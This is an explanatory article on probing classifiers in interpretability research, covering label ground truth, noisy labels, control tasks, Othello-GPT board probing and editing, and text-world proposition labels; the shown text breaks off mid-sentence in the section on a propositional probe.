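# Ground truth for probing classifiers: labels from artificial worlds and the lack of them in real text

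## What is a probing classifier, and why must its trainer know what is true?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a neural network's internal numbers. The network might be a language model processing a story, and the fact might be a word's part of speech or whether a key in the story is in a chest. If the probe predicts the fact well on examples outside its training data, researchers infer that the network's internal numbers carry information about it. The method took shape in the mid-2010s and is still among the most common ways to examine a network's internals. To train a probe, though, researchers need many examples for which someone already knows the fact. Linguists had labeled parts of speech in large collections of text long before anyone built a probe, but there were almost no existing labels for whether a sentence is true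 of the situation it describes.

### From tokens to activations

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, a list of perhaps 512 numbers in a small research model and several thousand in a large one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a position take in information from other positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from "the key" a few words earlier. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a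 rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, so a network with eight layers produces 800 activations for a text of a hundred tokens. Nobody decided what the numbers in these activations should represent, because training adjusts the network only to improve its predictions.

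### How a probe is trained

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take a reading and leave the network as it was. Their procedure has hardly changed since. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many inputs, and saves the activation $x$ at a chosen layer and position. Each saved activation gets a label, the value the probe should output. The researcher then fits

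$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible answer, $b$ is a set of offsets (some studies drop it), and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting means adjusting $W$ and $b$ until the probe gives the labels high probability on average. For this linear probe the problem is convex, so there are no false optima to get stuck in. With 512 numbers per activation and three possible answers, $W$ has 1,536 entries, which is tiny beside the network.

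The last step is to test the probe on pairs that were not used to fit it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) held back a fifth of their pairs for this test when they probed Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves.

The researcher uses the labels twice, first to fit the probe and then to score it. No step in the procedure tests whether the labels are correct.

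### Concepts and propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes probing for a concept, such as *cat*, from probing for a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false. A list of active concepts may not show which proposition a system represents, because *kill* and *humans* might both be active whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

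The two kinds of probe need different labels. For *cat*, the trainer shows the network pictures with and without cats, and anyone who looks at a picture can label it. Now take the sentences "The cat is on the mat", "The cat has just left the mat" and "Ann thinks the cat is on the mat". All three mention a cat and a mat. To train a probe for the proposition, the trainer needs a truth value for each example: in the situation at hand, is the cat on the mat or not? (The line is not perfectly sharp, since "this picture contains a cat" is a proposition too, but it is one that the picture settles.)

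Early probing work used labels of the first sort. Alain and Bengio reused the classes of MNIST and ImageNet, standard collections of handwritten digits and photographs, the same labels that had trained their networks. Researchers on language turned to text that linguists had already annotated. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, took parts of speech and syntax trees from the Penn Treebank, an annotated English corpus from 1993. A linguist can tag "walked" as a verb from the sentence alone, without knowing whether anybody walked, and a treebank does not record whether a sentence is true of its situation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, counts it as a limitation that researchers must choose the property in advance, because this ties them to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English and cover only certain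 properties.

### Chalmers's argument

To train a classifier, Chalmers writes, "we need to know the *ground truth* about world states in a domain". Ground truth is the actual value of a fact, known independently of the network under study. For a propositional probe, that means knowing whether the proposition is true. In Othello and in mini-worlds, which are small simulated settings with listed objects and rules, a program can compute the ground truth. Chalmers says it is "much more difficult" to get in realistic cases.

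The first half of this is hard to dispute, since it follows from what supervised training is. The second half is an empirical claim about difficulty, and Chalmers, who calls the text a rough draft, gives no worked example of it. The claim applies to some propositions more than others. Anyone can check in an encyclopedia that Paris is the capital of France, but it is harder to check whether the witness in a court transcript really saw the car, because the transcript may be the only record.

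The labels may not need to be perfect. A probe trained on approximate labels from annotators or another model might average out the labeling mistakes, depending on what kind they are.

### What wrong labels do

Take a yes-or-no fact, and suppose that the labels are wrong at random at rate $e$, with every label equally likely to be wrong. A probe of true accuracy $a$ scores a point in two cases: when it and the label are both right, which has probability $a(1-e)$, and when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)e$. Its measured accuracy is

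$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.1$ this gives $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$. A perfect probe would score 0.90, and a coin toss would score 0.50. Random errors move every score closer to one half but keep the order of the probes as long as $e$ is below one half. Anyone who knows $e$ can recover the true accuracy with $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) works out the more general case, with several classes and unequal error rates, for the best possible classifier.

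Random label errors also make the fitted probe worse, though this can often be fixed. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear probes on frozen image-recognition networks after corrupting some of the training labels, then scored them against correct labels. For one network, with 5,000 training images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 49.0 percent when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. Tuning the penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual labels, raised accuracy to 85.9 percent. But the tuning used 1,000 correctly labelled images, so the repair required some ground truth. The label errors were also artificial and the networks were not language models, so the exact figures may not hold for language models or for real labelling errors.

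Systematic errors are worse. Suppose that one statement in ten contains the word "not", and that the program which writes the labels ignores the word and so mislabels all of those statements. The error rate is still 10 percent. A probe that tracks the truth perfectly scores 0.90, but one that tracks whether each sentence would be true without its "not" scores 1.00, so training favours the wrong probe. Testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal the problem, because the same program labelled them. Knowing $e$ doesn't help either, because the formula assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, and here they are the same.

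*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of a text classifier trained on machine-made labels, acknowledges that its held-out labels came from the same generator as its training labels and contain the same kind of error. It estimates that random errors at a rate of 3.5 percent lower the classifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, while errors at the same rate that swap an answer for an easily confused one lower it by about 1.3. An independent labeller checking the multiple-choice questions disagreed with the labels 33 times, and in 18 of those cases it chose the easily confused answer, about twice the rate expected by chance. This small sample suggests that the labelling errors tend to be the more damaging kind. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes that human labels also reflect their annotators' confusions, and that a network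 trained for long enough fits them.

Labels in probing studies can also be wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its probes were trained on stored labels that mark some correct answers as incorrect, along with every answer the grader could not parse. If unparseable answers tend to have odd formatting, a probe could raise its score by detecting that formatting rather than failed reasoning.

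### Two standard safeguards

Even with correct labels, a high score can mislead, because the probe may have learned the task itself rather than revealing what the model had learned. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with. Two comparisons have become standard.

One control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, and a probe can use that. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall from 8 to 2 percent across layers of random features. For Othello-GPT, always answering "empty" gives the wrong state for a square 47 percent of the time. Li and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe on a randomised copy was wrong only about 26 percent of the time, so much of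 the board can be recovered from a network that has not been trained on Othello. On the trained network, the error was 1.7 percent at the best layer. The drop from 26 to 1.7 percent is the evidence that the network learned something, and measuring the drop from 47 percent would overstate it.

The other comparison keeps the trained network and replaces the task. Hewitt and Liang were worried that probes could memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem with a probe that can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore built control tasks, in which they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, gave every occurrence of the word that tag, and trained the probe again. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by recognising words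 and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

The results, on activations from a language model called ELMo, changed how people read probe scores:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on real tags, but the MLP memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its score of 97.3 is much weaker evidence about ELMo. For links in syntax trees, an MLP scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). These results are a large part of the case for linear probes, but they don't prove that information a linear probe misses is absent from the model.

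*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks look little like natural language. A control task labels "love" the same way throughout, although the word can be a noun or a verb, and the best model for the task is one that only memorises. A bigger problem for propositions is that control tasks attach labels to words, and Belinkov remarks that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Researchers now adapt them case by case. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations taken along a model's written reasoning and assigns random labels by position in the chain, because its probes might have exploited position as a shortcut.

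Neither safeguard tests whether the labels are correct. In the example of the ignored "not", a probe might predict the labelling program's mistaken labels well from the trained network and poorly from a randomised one, and also fail to predict random tags. It would then pass both checks despite having learned to predict the wrong thing.

### Decodable and used

Chalmers raises another objection to probes, which applies even when the labels are correct. Philosophical theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to information (what the state correlates with), use (what effects the state has in the system), or both. A probe measures only information. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation touches, so a probe can recover a fact that the model doesn't use.

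To test for use, researchers intervene: they edit the activation and see whether the network's output changes. One method removes the probe's direction $w$ from an activation $h$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

so that the probe has nothing left to read along that direction, and then measures how much worse the network does its ordinary job. Results have gone both ways. In the studies Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) improved a language model's handling of singular and plural verbs by adjusting its activations with a probe, whereas Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that properties with high probe scores could often go without much harm to the model. An unchanged output does not quite prove disuse, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. And for some purposes decodability is enough. An alarm that flags a dangerous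 internal state has to be accurate, and it need not explain what the state does.

Chalmers adds two limits. Probing suits belief-like states, and he sees no obvious way to extend it to goals or probabilities without independent information about what the system's goals are. A standard probe also covers only one proposition, so each new proposition needs a new probe and a new set of labels, though he describes a method that eases this somewhat by assembling propositions from probes for their parts. If people have to establish each truth value by hand, the work grows with every proposition. In Othello it barely grows, because, as Li and colleagues write, the function from moves to board is "straightforward to write a program to compute".

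## How does Othello supply a label for every square after every move?

Othello is a two-player game, black against white, on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, so it can change colour without leaving its square. Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers. In their orientation of the board, a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4.

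A player must place a disc on an empty square and flank the opponent, which means that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every disc in such a line then flips to the player's colour. Black moves first and the players alternate, except that a player who cannot flank anything skips a turn. The game ends when neither player can move.

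Othello has no chance or hidden information, so the list of moves determines the board, and a short program can reconstruct it. The program stores 64 entries, one per square, fills in the four starting discs and goes through the moves in order. For each move, it places a disc on the named square, checks all eight directions, and flips every line of opposing discs that ends at a disc of the mover's colour. It then passes the turn to the other player, or back to the same one if the other has no legal move, and saves a copy of the 64 entries. Each copy gives a label for every square after that move, so a 60-move game yields 60 × 64 = 3,840 labels. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-measures several probing results, notes that Othello-GPT takes at most 59 moves as input, so the last board has no corresponding activation.

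### Two moves, worked through

Suppose black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 is directly below C5, and the black disc on E5 is below that, so D5 turns black. White answers at C6. The diagonal from C6 runs through D5, which is now black, to the white disc on E4, so D5 turns white again. The table gives each square's colour and whether its disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

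| Square | Start, black to move | After C5, white to move | After C6, black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black, theirs | black, mine |
| C6 | empty | empty | white, theirs |
| D4 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | white, theirs | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| E4 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| E5 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |

D5 holds a disc from the start, so no move is ever played there and the network has no token for it. Its colour after the second move can only be worked out from "C5, C6" and the rules. That colour changes twice, while the relative label stays "theirs". A disc that nobody flips, such as the one on D4, keeps its colour, but its relative label changes with every move.

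The labels depend on the program's rules as well as on the moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) presents variants of the game in which the same list of moves can lead to different boards. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a flanked line flip, so the middle disc in a line of three keeps its colour. In another, flanked discs are removed from the board. A program with the wrong flipping rule would make systematic errors, which held-out examples do not reveal. In Othello, though, the mistake would probably be noticed quickly, because the program would soon reach a recorded move that is illegal on the board it has computed.

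### A network that receives only moves

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to continue lists of moves would learn to represent the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and its activations are vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The vectors for these squares start out random, so the network initially has no information that C4 is next to B4.

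One copy of the model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another trained on championship games from two online archives, which supplied about 140,000. In a random game every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves and gives none to illegal ones, regardless of how good each move is.

Li and colleagues tested the networks by checking whether each one's most probable next move was legal at every step of unseen games. The move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17 percent for the championship network, and 93.29 percent for an untrained one. The championship network's faults go further than its 5.17 percent suggests. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applies a stricter measure to the random-game network by adding up the probability it gives to all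 illegal moves. This total grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58.

A network could in principle reach a low error rate by memorising whole games. To rule this out, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of black's four possible openings. That removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still 0.02 percent, although the training data contained none of the test sequences from the missing quarter. The boards in those sequences may not all be new, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network never receives a board as input.

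### Probing for colour

The probes had to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Li and colleagues tried a linear probe and a nonlinear one with a single hidden layer,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table shows the range of error rates, in percent, across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
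|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

The linear probe's error rate never fell below 20 percent, and training the network lowered it by only a few points, whereas it lowered the nonlinear probe's error rate a great deal. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

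A linear function of the moves can separate occupied squares from empty ones, since a square is occupied once a player has moved there. Only the colours are difficult to determine, because a disc may be flipped many moves later by a move several squares away.

### Editing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the board that the probe read and watched the predictions. Their method runs probe training in reverse. They held the probe fixed, chose a board $B'$ that differs from the real one in a single square, and adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps:

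$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(x), B'\big)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Editing one layer was not enough. When they changed a disc at the fifth layer, a probe at the next layer showed the original disc again, because attention brought in information from unedited earlier positions. They therefore repeated the edit at each later layer, always at the most recent move. Editing five layers, from the fourth to the last, worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting later left too little computation for the new board to affect the prediction.

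In a test case based on the example above, black can legally play C7, D6, E3 or F4 after C5 and C6. If D5 is changed from white to black, D6 becomes illegal because it no longer flanks anything, while B7 and F3 become legal because each now has a white disc between it and D5. The correct list is then B7, C7, E3, F3 and F4. Li and colleagues took the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted wrong moves and missing moves together. A network that ignored the edit would predict the original four moves and some fifth square. Unless the fifth guess happened to be right, it would make four errors by including D6 and the fifth square and missing B7 and F3.

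In 1,000 test cases on boards that can occur in play, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, on boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edited board in the example is unreachable because it has four black discs and two white, whereas each side always has three after two moves. The network never trained on a game that led to an unreachable board, so it cannot have memorised which moves are legal on one. The later layers must apply something like the flanking rule to whatever board the activation encodes.

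Li and colleagues used the same edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

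### The same squares with different labels

The success of these edits made the failure of the linear probe more puzzling. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave two possible explanations in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Either the network stores colours in a nonlinear form, or it stores simpler facts linearly and the nonlinear probe computes the colours from them. By his account, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted the linear explanation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the nonlinear one.

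Nanda's clue came from single neurons. On odd moves, one neuron in the fifth layer was active when a certain square was white and another was black. On even moves, it was active when those colours were reversed. This makes sense as a detector of "theirs" and "mine" rather than of white and black, because one network predicts the moves of both players, and black's legal moves become white's if every disc changes colour.

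In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the network that Li and colleagues had released. They relabelled the same boards, changing black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty. Their linear probe was at most about 75 percent accurate with colour labels but 99.6 percent accurate with relative labels, compared with 98.7 percent for the nonlinear probe on colours. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and found nearly the same gap, with at most 75.8 percent for colour labels and 99.5 percent for relative labels.

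### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

Write $r = +1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $r = -1$ for one that is "theirs". Let $t = +1$ when black is about to move and $t = -1$ when white is. If $c = +1$ means black and $c = -1$ means white, then

$$c = r\,t.$$

After black's opening move, for example, D5 is "theirs" and white is to move, so $c = (-1)(-1) = +1$ and the disc is black.

Suppose the network stores $r$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum $s = ar + bt + d$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases, $r = t = 1$ and $r = t = -1$, give the scores $a + b + d$ and $-a - b + d$. Both must be positive, so their sum, $2d$, must be positive. The two white cases give $a - b + d$ and $-a + b + d$. Both must be negative, so their sum, also $2d$, must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions,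 which is known as the XOR problem. When the four cases are equally common, fitting the probe drives $a$ and $b$ to zero, and the probe does no better than chance.

The linear probe should therefore score roughly 76.5 percent. About 53 percent of the labels are "empty", which are easy to get right, and random guessing gets half of the other 47 percent. Nanda and colleagues measured 75 percent, and Li and colleagues measured between 77 and 80 percent, depending on the layer. Nearly all of the linear probe's score therefore came from telling occupied squares from empty ones. *How High Is 0.6?* places the linear probe's 74.5 percent below the score available without computing any flips.

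The hidden layer of a nonlinear probe removes the obstacle, because

$$r\,t = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r-t) - 1,$$

so a few hidden units per square are enough to turn relative labels into colours. Nanda suspected that Li's nonlinear probe had learned something of this kind. If so, the last step of the computation took place in the probe and not in the network.

One way to check the explanation is to train one linear probe only on positions where black is to move and another only on positions where white is. Within each set $t$ is constant, so colour and relative label differ at most in name, and a linear probe should be able to predict colours. Nanda found that both probes came close to perfect accuracy and that their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. When he trained a single probe on both sets together, the two patterns cancelled.

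Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" into "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at every layer, instead of taking repeated small steps. On Li's benchmark, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which is consistent with a network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs".

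### Correct labels in the wrong vocabulary

Black, white and empty were correct labels for every square, but they still led to a wrong conclusion about how the network stores the board. Li and colleagues had run the usual checks: they compared the trained network with a random one, and they edited activations and saw the predictions change accordingly. Both checks succeeded because the nonlinear probe had found the board, so they did not expose the mistake. The labels left out a more convenient description of the same board, which records whose disc is on each square relative to the player. A linear probe can read "D5 holds an opponent's disc" from this network, but not "D5 is black".

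Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since a person looking at the board would think first of black and white. They also doubt that there is always a fact about which description is natural. For example, if a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects, that neuron could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. In Othello, though, the choice mattered in practice, because the relative labels led to a simpler probe and a simpler edit.

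Trying a different set of labels takes almost no extra work, because the program has already computed the board. The blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025) stores black as +1, empty as 0 and white as −1, and gets the relative labels, "mine" and "theirs", by reversing the signs on every second board. Nanda and colleagues also assign these labels by whether the move is odd or even. This method fails after a skipped turn if the list of moves does not record the skip, and a vocabulary of 60 squares has no token for one. The two labels would then be swapped until the next skip. The error is easy to fix, because the labelling program tracks whose turn it is, but it shows that even computed labels can be wrong.

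The same program can also label which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these flips, and it reached an F1 score (a measure that suits rare labels better than accuracy) of 97 percent. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Nobody had expected the network to represent flips separately, because they are useful for updating a board one move at a time, as a player might, and a transformer does not work that way. It has eight layers in which to compute the board after every move.

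### Where the board representation is used

Even where probe scores are high, the network may use the board more in some layers and stages of the game than in others. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the network's internal board was most effective in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probe was near its most accurate there. They also trained a one-layer, one-head network that played legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe recovered much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing that board did not change the next move, so a small Othello network can contain readable information about the board without using it.

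Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board first became readable with the layer at which the predicted moves first became correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the one where the board became readable, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation after move 30 still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the representation still affects the predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side.

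The edits would be harder to interpret if the network kept a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for one by removing the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which is good evidence against a second linear copy at that layer. Always answering "empty" should do better than 33 percent, though, so perhaps the test gave the three labels equal weight.

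### What later work on Othello has changed

A linear probe for the whole board learns 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a state. It learns "D5 is mine" and "D5 is theirs" as if they had nothing in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe out of shared parts. It learns one vector $u_s$ for each square $s$, one vector $v_c$ for each state $c$, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

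$$\ell_{s,c} = u_s^\top B\, v_c.$$

The probe still reached 99 percent accuracy with 52 numbers per square and two per state, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the ordinary linear probe to the same size, its accuracy dropped to 85 percent. The 192 directions therefore share a good deal of structure, and that structure is more specific than simple redundancy.

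The new probe had no information about which squares were adjacent, yet about 60 percent of the nearest neighbours among its square vectors were neighbours on the board. Some of this could come from the games, because nearby squares tend to have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on random codes for the same boards. For that probe, distances along rows and columns explained 24 percent of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 54 percent for Othello-GPT. Edits with the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself builds its board from squares and states in this way, and they point out that a researcher has to know in advance what structure to look for.

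Chawla and colleagues also trained single networks on standard Othello mixed with one of their variants. A linear probe trained on the standard game could edit the variant's board almost as well as the variant's own probe, even when the variant removes flanked discs. The "mine" and "yours" directions are therefore not specific to one set of rules. But in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), simpler rules made networks harder to edit. Under the standard rules, every editing method worked on both reachable and unreachable boards. In a variant without flipping, a probe could still read the board at every step, but edits with the probe failed. One reason may be that discs never change colour in such a game, so the training data contain no evidence of what should follow if one did. The interventions of 2022 and 2023 may have worked so cleanly partly because of the flipping rule,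 and they are weaker evidence about settings where facts, once true, stay true.

Cao and colleagues labelled moves rather than squares. A program that knows the rules can determine whether a move is legal and, if it isn't, whether it lands on an occupied square, flanks nothing, or would have been legal on the opponent's turn. Linear probes could distinguish these kinds of move from the activations after layer 5. Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training on labels, by measuring how far the activation shifts from one move to the next and comparing the shifts before and after each move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this method ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They still needed the program's labels to calculate that figure.

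## How do small text worlds label the propositions a story makes true?

To label propositions about a story, such as "the key is in the chest", researchers use text games and similar small worlds, in which a program stores a list of facts and updates it whenever something happens.

Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, present a program that generates such games. The player types commands, for example "take apple", and reads the result. The program stores the world state as a list of the facts that currently hold. For a kitchen with an apple in an open fridge, the list is

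$$\mathrm{at}(\text{fridge},\text{kitchen}),\ \mathrm{at}(\text{table},\text{kitchen}),\ \mathrm{in}(\text{apple},\text{fridge}),\ \mathrm{open}(\text{fridge}),\ \mathrm{at}(P,\text{kitchen}),$$

where $P$ is the player. Anything missing from the list is false. Each command has a rule that deletes some facts and adds others. For taking an item $F$ out of a container $C$ in a room $R$, the rule is

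$$\mathrm{in}(F,C)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathrm{in}(F,I)\qquad\text{provided that } \mathrm{at}(P,R),\ \mathrm{at}(C,R)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{open}(C),$$

where $I$ is the player's inventory. Côté and colleagues write this rule for food, but it works the same way for a key in a chest: the program deletes in(key, chest) and adds in(key, $I$).

The program generates text from the world state by filling templates with the facts the player can observe and varying the wording with synonyms. Because the state exists before the text, nobody has to interpret a sentence to label it. In Othello, by contrast, a program works out the board from the moves. People who write both the text and the facts by hand make mistakes. In the example kitchen, the fridge is closed in the introductory prose but open in the list of facts.

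### Information states

The program's list covers the whole game, including rooms the player has never entered. A language model that receives only the text may be unable to infer some of those facts. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) addresses this problem with a concept from formal semantics.

A *situation* is a complete specification of the world, with every proposition either true or false. An *information state* $I$ is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. It gives each proposition $\varphi$ one of three values:

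$$I(\varphi)=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ holds in every situation in } I,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ holds in none of them},\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the world contains only a chest, a key and an apple. Three propositions can each be true or false: the key is in the chest, the apple is in the chest, and somebody has eaten the apple. That makes eight combinations, or six if an eaten apple cannot be in a chest. The table tracks the labels through two sentences.

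| Proposition | Before any text | "The only thing in the chest is an old key" | "You pick up the key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains(chest, key) | unknown | true | false |
| contains(chest, apple) | unknown | false | false |
| empty(chest) | unknown | false | true |
| eaten(apple) | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The first sentence rules out four of the six situations. The second changes both remaining situations without ruling either out. In each, the key leaves the chest and the chest becomes empty. The second sentence doesn't mention the chest, so a probe that only detected which words occur near each other would have little evidence of these changes.

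The label "unknown" means that the text doesn't settle whether a proposition is true. In the game itself, somebody either has or hasn't eaten the apple, and the program records which. A researcher therefore has to choose between labelling what is true in the game and labelling what the text settles. The second choice is fairer for a model that has only the text, because a reader could only guess at facts the text leaves open.

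### Alchemy and TextWorld

Li, Nye and Andreas used two datasets. In one, Alchemy, people wrote instructions to drain, pour or mix coloured liquids in seven beakers, and each instruction is paired with the resulting contents. Each text opens with a fixed description of what every beaker holds. If the fourth beaker starts with two units of red, draining two units leaves it empty. The propositions have the form "beaker $b$ has $v$ units of colour $c$". Since the starting contents are known and every instruction has exactly one outcome, the information state always contains a single situation, and no proposition is unknown.

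Alchemy is unusual in combining instructions written by people with computed labels. Even when an instruction is loosely worded, the label records what happened to the beakers.

In TextWorld, the game engine generates both the sentences and the facts. Li, Nye and Andreas sampled 4,000 playthroughs of 79 generated worlds for training and 500 playthroughs of nine other worlds for testing. Some playthroughs came from an agent that played perfectly, and others from agents that mixed in random actions. Because an agent may finish without opening a drawer or visiting the kitchen, many propositions remain unknown, and the engine's list of facts does not mark which ones.

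To compute the unknowns exactly, a program would have to check every world that fits the playthrough, and the number of possible worlds grows exponentially with the number of rooms and objects. Li, Nye and Andreas considered a simple rule, that a player knows only about things it has seen or handled, but rejected it because the generated worlds resemble one another, so a player with experience of many games can predict some facts about rooms it has not entered. Instead they trained a separate language model to list the true and false propositions for a playthrough. They kept the answers it was confident about and labelled the remaining propositions unknown.

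An "unknown" label in the TextWorld data therefore reflects a neural network's uncertainty. The labeller was a copy of BART, one of the two models the study probes. The same playthroughs could cause errors in both the labeller and the probed BART. A probe would then score higher for reproducing the labeller's errors, a problem that Alchemy does not have.

### A single probe for all the propositions

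BART and T5 are small language models (139 and 220 million parameters in the versions used here). Each has an encoder, which turns the whole input into activations, and a decoder, which writes a continuation from them. Li, Nye and Andreas first trained both models to continue the texts in each dataset, then froze them and applied a three-part probe to the encoder.

The *proposition embedder* turns a proposition into a vector $e$. It puts the proposition into words, such as "the chest is open", runs them through the same encoder and averages the activations. The *localizer* decides which of the story's activations to read, and averages those into a vector $z$. In Alchemy it takes the phrase that gave the beaker's initial contents. In TextWorld it takes every mention of the entity, or of both entities if the proposition relates two. Finally, a *linear classifier* combines the two vectors. For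 TextWorld it computes one score for each label,

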